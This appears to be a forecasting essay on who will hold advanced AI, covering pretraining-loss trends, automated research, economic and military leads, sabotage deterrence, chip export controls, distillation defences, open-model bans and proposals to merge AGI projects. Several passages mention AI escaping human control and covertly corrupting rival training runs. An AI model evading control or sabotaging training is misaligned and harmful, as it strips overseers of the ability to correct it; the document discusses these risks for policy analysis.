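In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a 2026 model that began solving major problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 37 to 47 percent.

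Most of the improvement since GPT-4 is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Automated research is only one possible reason for the acceleration. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of compute to spare. If so, the steep fall is largely a one-off and should slow.

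The loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns in the final stages of training, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o3. A company could therefore have the lowest loss without having the most capable model.

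OpenAI's curve covers only one company, so it doesn't show the gap between rivals. Microsoft has since measured its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test data and got 0.819, about 0.06 worse than OpenAI's mathematics model, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI would take about four and a half months to improve by 0.06 at its 2026 pace, but nearly three years at its earlier pace. Microsoft could therefore be close behind or too far behind to catch up, depending on whether it can now improve as fast as OpenAI did in 2026.

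### How good AI is at research

*TasteVal* (October 2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, tests whether AI can choose useful experiments. The AI designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. AI's efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

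If the result carries over to a real laboratory, an AI company with Opus 5.5 could get as much from its experiments as one that relies on human experts and has more than twice the compute. But Anthropic sells Opus 5.5, so rivals can buy the same help unless Anthropic refuses them. Anthropic's own advantage comes only from any better models it has not released.

Other results from 2026 are less impressive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. It gave AI agents up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. Volunteers had already made the training program more than 20 times faster, so the easy improvements were gone. Both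 models are also now out of date.

Companies' own estimates are hard to interpret. In July, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic staff reported being about four times as productive with a model called Mythos Preview, and that their output of finished code had risen eightfold. But only 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests, and that the difference is growing. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company whose staff reported the speed-up.

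AI's progress in mathematics has persuaded some people that research will soon speed up much more. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. OpenAI's post makes a similar comparison and suggests that fundamental advances in pretraining could start arriving in quick succession as soon as 2027.

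The researcher Ege Erdil remains doubtful. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he had argued that research also needs compute for experiments, so adding more artificial researchers would bring diminishing gains. Checking a mathematical proof by computer takes little compute, but testing whether a training method works at large scale usually requires a large training run. OpenAI accepts that AI research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but replies that people have often missed simple ideas for years.

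I think mathematics is better evidence that AI can have good ideas than evidence about how fast a laboratory can test them.

Even if Patel is right, several companies could automate their research within a few months of one another. An early date for automation makes any lead more valuable, but it doesn't show which company will have one.

### Secret methods and leaks

Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities, and that people outside Anthropic had usually overestimated how much compute its models needed. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so about 29,000 of them could complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $140 million, which many companies and most governments could afford.

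Followers lack the leader's methods, and the staff and failed experiments that produced them. This favours the leader as long as it keeps its methods secret. Once a method becomes known, a follower needs only a moderately large data centre to use it. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments need so much of it, so a follower with few chips could copy today's method and still be slow to find the next one.

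Anthropic is trying to keep its methods secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, as saying that Anthropic redacted METR's report partly because the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. This concern suggests that the methods would also work at other companies.

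The last big change in methods did not stay exclusive for long. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 and hid its full reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained the model.

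### Decisive economic advantage

A growing technical lead would not automatically make its holder powerful. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models how a lead might bring power through ordinary economic growth. A country or bloc has a decisive economic advantage when its early lead compounds, widening the gap in productivity and income until the follower can no longer restore the balance in any useful amount of time. The claim concerns resources, and Sytsma takes no position on whether the richer bloc could or would dominate the other politically.

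The model follows the gaps between two blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. If hardware is plentiful, the first two change as follows once the initial head start is over:

change in quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × use gap

change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × use gap

The two λ terms are normally negative, because followers imitate the leader and its market fills up. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and ρ how much better AI increases its use. When both λ terms are negative, the lead grows if

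β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

In one of Sytsma's examples, each gap would close by about 15 percent a year if left alone, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4. If hardware were plentiful, the lead would grow, because the product of β and ρ (0.08) is greater than the product of the two closing rates (0.0225). But hardware is scarce, so the leader cannot use its AI as widely as it wants, and the lead grows only if the leader reinvests its income in new hardware quickly enough. In this example it doesn't, and the gap slowly closes. Hardware shortages can also protect a leader if its extra income lets it build data centres faster than the follower can.

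If λₓ is positive, better AI speeds up AI research and the leader keeps the benefit, so its lead grows even if wider use adds nothing to it.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. Averaged over all the settings, the results after 20 years were:

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead fades | 21% |
| The lead grows, but the leader is less than 100 times as rich | 28% |
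| The leader is at least 100 times as rich | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader was about 30 percent richer on average, which hardly seems decisive. The last group made up 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on how long the initial head start lasted and how quickly investment responded.

These shares are not probabilities, and the largest depends heavily on the range chosen for λₓ. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed that AI research is self-reinforcing in the leader's favour. A hundredfold gap emerged in 1,942 of those roughly 2,500 runs, but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-reinforcing research a 20 percent chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20 percent instead of 51.

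The top value of 0.5 comes from assuming that automation makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. The same calculation gives about 0.18 using METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. That is still positive, but the calculation assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If its rivals have done the same, the leader may have no advantage to compound.

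A runaway economy would also take time to develop. With self-reinforcing research, the runs that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average. Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A medium-strength campaign to restrict the leader's chips and slow its construction prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5 percent of cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 6 percent of cases with it.

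The model assumes that AGI can replace all human labour, works reliably and stays under control. It also assumes that followers catch up at a constant rate. Sytsma notes that if followers tried harder as the gap grew, the lead would tend to level off at a very large but finite size. Even a hundredfold gap between two blocs would not determine who holds AI inside the richer one, which might contain five competing companies. The poorer bloc might also have an older AGI of its own.

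### Military power

Few governments would wait 20 years to see how such a contest ended. The leading country might try to disarm its rivals first, but nuclear weapons make that extremely dangerous. Suppose a rival has 50 hidden missile launchers and submarines, and the leader's AI gives it a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only about 60 percent. Even at 99.9 percent each, there is a 5 percent chance that at least one survives, and one submarine can destroy several cities.

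The attacker might do better to disable the systems that send launch orders, or to build defences that stop the surviving missiles, than to try to find every launcher. But nobody could fully test such an attack in advance, and the attacker could lose its largest cities if it failed. A superintelligent adviser might reduce the uncertainty, if its owners trusted it enough to risk the country on its answer.

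Construction time would be another obstacle. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. AI might shorten these times, but missile defences and robot armies would still need factories, materials and testing. During construction, rivals could see what the leader was building. If they were four months behind and could build as fast, they would have the same weapons four months later.

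Cyberattacks need much less construction. A leader could use AI to break into a rival's data centres and slow its research, then use the extra time to build up its forces. This is the most plausible way for a short lead to become a long one, because the leader would only have to stop the follower from catching up, not win a war in the first few months. The follower would have a strong reason to try the same thing first.

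### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could stop any country from trying to dominate the others. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait to see whether the superintelligence was used against them. They could spy on it, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

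The argument relies on AI projects being easier to damage than to defend. A large data centre cannot move, and it depends on power lines, cooling and thousands of employees. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes the great powers' situation, but they want to make it more stable. For example, states could agree on which projects would provoke an attack, and they could build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

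The threat works only if rivals can tell when a project has become dangerous. Satellite images can reveal a big data centre but not a better algorithm, and Anthropic's disclosures suggest that algorithms have recently mattered more than the size of the training run. Even after 11 weeks inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, METR could say only that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so a rival might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

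The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, when everyone knows what has happened. MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on what it thinks a rival is about to do. If the rival has nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres could start the war that the policy was supposed to prevent. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war but also does less damage, since the victim can restore copies of its models and move the work elsewhere.

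However, a delay may be enough in a close race. The leading companies are only weeks apart, so sabotage that set the leader back two months would put it behind a rival. If a project were two years ahead, rivals would have to repeat the attack many times while its defences improved. MAIM is therefore better at keeping a race close than at helping a country that is far behind catch up. It also does little to stop AI from spreading. To limit that spread, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang separately recommend that states keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

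Mutual sabotage may happen even if nobody designs it as a policy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated but each does better by sabotaging the other. These invented scores show the problem, with the American score first:

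| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever China does, the United States gains a point by choosing sabotage, and the same is true for China. So both choose sabotage and end up with two points each, when they could have had three each if neither had.

Root finds that the possibility of new "wonder weapons" and of pre-emptive strikes makes the contest less stable. Repeated play also makes it less stable, even though repetition usually helps cooperation by letting players punish cheats later. This threat is weaker if one player might win outright before then.

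A danger that both countries share could change the result. Suppose that hostility raises the risk of an AI disaster, so each country loses two points unless both cooperate. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival now gets two points instead of four, so it would do better to cooperate and get three. But sabotage is still the best reply to sabotage. Cooperation becomes possible but depends on each side trusting the other to cooperate, which fits Root's cautious conclusion that shared risks "could create conditions for cooperation".

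*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues for reducing the damage from coming second, since a country that expects to survive second place has less reason to attack the leader. It argues that belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous because it drives countries into an all-out race. It recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new weapons, so that the United States could withstand a rival's breakthrough.

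### Would AGI bring dominance?

*Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It concentrates on futures in which AI progresses rapidly, largely automates its own research and provides great military power, and no international agreement prevents this. The superpowers then race for an overwhelming advantage. If such an advantage is possible, the paper predicts that one superpower will dominate the world, a desperate rival will start a war first, or everyone will lose control of the AI. Smaller countries can neither win the race nor stop it, so their safety depends on what the superpowers do.

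CNAS is far less sure that AGI would bring dominance. Its report argues that a state would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this could sometimes be unworkable. AGI might strengthen a country through economic growth, military technology or influence over information, but it might also weaken the country that built it through loss of control or political upheaval.

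These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, since the 2025 paper considers what would follow if AI could provide an overwhelming advantage, while CNAS questions whether it would. The harder disagreement is about how quickly AI could provide that advantage. If AI can design weapons, organise their production and defeat a rival's defences within months, the practical obstacles CNAS describes will not hold the leader back for long. If each step takes years, the race described in the 2025 paper may continue without a winner.

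CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. China could make the same plan. Theft is often more attractive than sabotage because it gives the thief the AI as well as ending the leader's monopoly, which would leave two holders instead of one. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be gradual or hard to observe, in which case neither government would know exactly when to act.

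### Four combinations

| | The lead brings lasting control | The lead does not bring lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| The lead grows | Centralised, and likely to stay so | Centralised at first, then probably multipolar |
| The lead does not grow | Centralised if the leader acts quickly and succeeds | Multipolar or decentralised |

If an early lead grows and becomes lasting control, the result is the classic scenario in which one group holds advanced AI. This requires the leader's research to speed up more than everyone else's, its methods to stay secret, and its rivals to fail to stop it in time. The evidence from 2026 supports only part of this, since AI is speeding up research but none of the leading companies has pulled far ahead of the others.

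A lead could also grow without bringing control. One country might have by far the best AI for several years but be unable to disarm a nuclear rival, which would leave that rival time to steal the AI or build its own. Forecasters who expect this should classify advanced AI as centralised in the year AGI arrives and probably as multipolar 20 years later.

A small lead could bring control if its holder used it at once, for example by crippling every rival's data centres in a single cyberattack. A government could also gain control without attacking another country, by taking over the AI companies on its own territory and cutting off everyone else's supply of chips. Either attempt might fail, which could lead to war or to a long period in which countries that still have AI sabotage each other.

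If leads neither grow nor bring control, several developers will keep reaching each new level of capability at about the same time. This is closest to what has happened so far. What they publish will then determine whether the result is multipolar or decentralised.

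## What governments and developers choose to restrict or share

If no developer pulls far ahead, who holds advanced AI will depend heavily on policy. Governments decide who may buy or rent advanced chips, and developers decide whether to publish a model, sell access to it or keep it to themselves. Forecasters have to predict these decisions, which can change quickly. In January 2026 the US government made it easier to sell advanced chips to China. In November it made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent such chips abroad.

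### Chips and rented computing

The US government restricts chip sales to keep Chinese developers behind. If the restrictions work, they make a rivalry between countries less likely. They also make wide access less likely, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

For years American export controls had a large gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, had advised that they did not cover renting out computing power, since the customer receives no hardware or software (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). After the United States restricted another Nvidia chip in April 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance trained more of their models in South-East Asian data centres, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*, a summary of Financial Times reporting.

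The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of advanced model weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Trump administration declined to enforce it.

The policy first became looser in January 2026, when BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The government takes a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. One of the conditions listed in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) is that the exporter must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.

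The November rule covers renting by requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, so the limit allows small experiments but not a large training run. A developer cannot avoid the limit by splitting one run between several data centres, because BIS counts linked centres together. The rule also applies to chips already installed, and some operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

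Within days, the rule reportedly led Moonshot to drop a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Business Times. The company has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe, where the rule also applies, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

The controls could eventually backfire. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The effect differs by company because Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its chips.

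It will be difficult for China to do without Nvidia's chips. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and Nvidia's Rubin at 50 quadrillion. On this measure alone, China would need about 25 of the Huawei chips to match one Rubin, and would then have to make them work together reliably.

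Enforcement is also uncertain. In July a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If the official was right, Chinese developers can obtain some banned chips.

The timing of the November rule may have been hard to predict, though some tightening was foreseeable because the House of Representatives had passed a bill with a similar aim in January. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quotes Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, who attributed the rule to the controversy around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned as chief executive days before the rule came out, and Nvidia reinstated him a week after it.

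### Defences against distillation

A developer can slow its followers by making its models harder to distil. This makes it more likely that only a few groups will hold advanced AI, because a follower that cannot learn from the best models has to discover more for itself.

In September 2026 Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the model's architecture.

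The Business Times' sources say that better defences have slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot, which suggests that distillation had been helping them. But one source said that Moonshot had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta. Defences at two companies achieve much less if a third sells access to an unprotected model that is almost as good. All the leading developers would have to protect their models without making them worse for paying customers.

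Followers can also respond to restrictions by becoming more efficient. Z.AI's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. A developer that learns to build capable models with fewer resources could keep that advantage after it regains access to chips and data.

### Limits on open models

The US government could also restrict the open models themselves. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Thorbecke's *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*. Reports soon followed that Washington might restrict the use of Chinese models.

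American companies objected to a ban on Chinese open-weight models in two open letters. The first, from 179 start-ups, came out on 22 July, according to Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and others published the second two days later, and it had 133 signatories by 28 July. The start-ups had the most to lose. One founder told Politico that a ban would make hundreds of companies close immediately, according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*.

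The same article cites anonymous sources who said senior officials never seriously considered an outright ban. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred to ban particular models on national security grounds. It also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the second letter; Anthropic had signed neither letter. FuneralAI later wrote that nothing had yet happened to K3.

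The letters show that a widely used open model gains defenders, so a ban becomes harder to impose the longer a government waits. They do not prove that industry opposition stopped a ban, since the officials may not have wanted one.

A ban would have reduced access in the United States more than elsewhere. The start-ups argued that blocking downloads would not stop the models from spreading. But few people can run K3 themselves, so a ban on hosting could cut off most American users even if all existing copies remained.

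On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites or apps. Technology already made public in open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

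As drafted, the controls would barely reduce access to existing models, and the exemption makes it more likely that China will keep publishing models for now. But the licensing system would make it easier to stop publication later. Even with a simplified licence, the government would have to approve each release, and it could start refusing if Chinese models took the lead or if one of them helped with a serious attack.

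Chinese companies can also stop publishing model weights on their own. Alibaba built its reputation among developers on open Qwen models but offers Qwen 4 only as a service, while Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Forecasters therefore should not assume that China has a single policy of publishing its models, and public access near the frontier may depend on two or three companies. Alibaba closed Qwen 4 without having taken the lead, so developers can lose interest in openness even when they are not ahead.

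Bills before the US Congress could affect who may build or release AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law, that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. That would probably affect open-weight developers most, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The cost of approval could also discourage newcomers, leaving fewer companies at the frontier.

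### What developers hold back

Developers already restrict some of their best AI without a law requiring it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains how Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

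Anthropic offers the same model as two products, which lets the public use nearly all of its abilities while a small group gets the dangerous ones. Anthropic keeps the weights of both, so neither product affects who holds the model. But a forecast of who can use the model needs to specify which ability it means, because the model is widely available for writing software and tightly restricted for some kinds of hacking.

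In December, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld findings about weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and started adding safeguards to stop other models from helping with new attacks.

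The case is multipolar because two competitors have the ability and both keep it to themselves. A forecaster might think the ability had begun to spread if they looked only at the number of holders, or that it was centralised if they looked only at public access.

The case also shows that one developer can achieve little by staying silent. If Anthropic had kept its findings secret and OpenAI had published, everyone would have known about the weaknesses anyway. The two companies coordinated, but two research teams had reached the same kind of result independently, so a third could well do so too. Their joint statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs".

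Withholding the methods mainly gives organisations time to fix their systems. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027. If open-weight models gained the same ability within eight months of the announcement, it would be publicly available by August 2027, soon after the companies expect to finish. Organisations that take several years to replace their software would still be exposed.

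### One project or several

Governments could most change who holds advanced AI by merging the leading projects. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The US government has since done much less. In October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

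Hadshar and Davidson examine the idea of a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The case for a merger is that Western companies would no longer race one another, could pool their compute and would have fewer systems to protect from theft. Fewer projects might also mean fewer chances for somebody to build an AI that nobody can control.

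Hadshar and Davidson, however, argue that regulation could restrain the race without merging AI projects into one, and that competition can improve safety when companies examine one another's systems. They worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct. It also would not need to sell its best AI to keep up, so everyone else would have worse AI than they would under competition.

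A merger might also provoke China to merge its own projects, try harder to steal model weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off America's chip supply. Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China 28, and a merger changes how fast each works. The speeds here are invented.

| American speed-up | Chinese speed-up | American lead at AGI |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 months |
| 25% | None | 8.8 months |
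| 25% | 25% | 3.2 months |
| 10% | 25% | 0.6 months |

A merger of American AI companies would more than double the US lead over China if China did nothing, but would shrink it if China sped up equally. If bureaucracy also wasted much of the American gain, the lead would almost disappear. Even in the best case, China would reach AGI nine months after the United States unless something stopped it. The merger would therefore reduce the number of holders, but probably to two rather than one.

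Hadshar and Davidson think that merging AGI projects would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. They also reject the common claim that a merger is inevitable. Economies of scale favour fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can each cover their costs (in Cournot's model, the threshold is 2.25 times). Governments could get what they need through defence contracts, without owning a project.

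One of several proposals for keeping one developer from pulling far ahead of its rivals is for a government to make the leader sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, such a model is about 15 months behind, so the rule would do nothing in a race as close as today's. If progress became ten times faster, the gap would be only about seven weeks. Unlike a limit set in months, this one would tighten automatically during a fast takeoff.

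An international project would share control among governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental organisation that ran early communications satellites. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop frontier training outside the project and pay one or more companies to build AGI for them.

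The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. These measures matter both for safety and for deciding who counts as the holder. Without them, the United States could take the AGI for itself, and the single holder would in effect be the United States rather than the coalition.

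Countries outside the project could get cheap access and a share of the equity if they stopped training frontier models. Those that refused would lose AI-related trade. These terms give China a reason to cooperate, and the plan is to encourage it to join, though not as a founder. But a Chinese government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power might consider cheap access a poor substitute for having its own AGI. The proposal includes the caveat that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

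Companies could also coordinate without merging. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recommends an antitrust waiver that would let AI companies test one another's models and make safety agreements, followed by similar contacts with China. Advanced AI would still have several holders, but they might race each other less.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

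Predictions about who will hold AI can influence who does. Hadshar and Davidson describe people who believe centralisation is inevitable and so conclude that governments should start on a good version early. If officials agree, centralisation becomes more likely. According to Forethought's later proposal, an international project is more likely if American leaders expect AI to improve explosively, and Forethought suggests making them more aware of that possibility.

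A forecast can also defeat itself. Suppose a single holder has a 40 percent chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each 10 points in a published forecast frighten governments into measures that cut the real chance by 5 points. A forecaster who publishes 40 percent is then wrong, because the real chance falls to 20. The only number that remains true after publication is about 27 percent, the solution of

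p = 0.40 − 0.5p

More than one forecast can be accurate when publishing a forecast affects what a government does. Suppose a government would start a national project only if forecasters put the chance of a single holder at 50 percent or more, and that this chance is 20 percent without the project and 60 percent with it. A published forecast of either 20 or 60 percent would then be accurate. Few individual forecasts have that much influence, but a view shared by most experts might.

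Forecasters can limit the problem by estimating the probability of each outcome under each policy, then judging how likely each policy is. A reader who disagrees about the politics can change the policy probabilities and keep the rest of the forecast.

The same policy can also have opposite effects at different times. Chip controls may leave China further behind in 2027, which makes it less likely that two countries will share the frontier. By 2035 the same controls may have led China to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off, which would make a lasting rivalry more likely. BIS could also change the terms long before then, since the November rule is interim and open for public comment until 19 January 2027.
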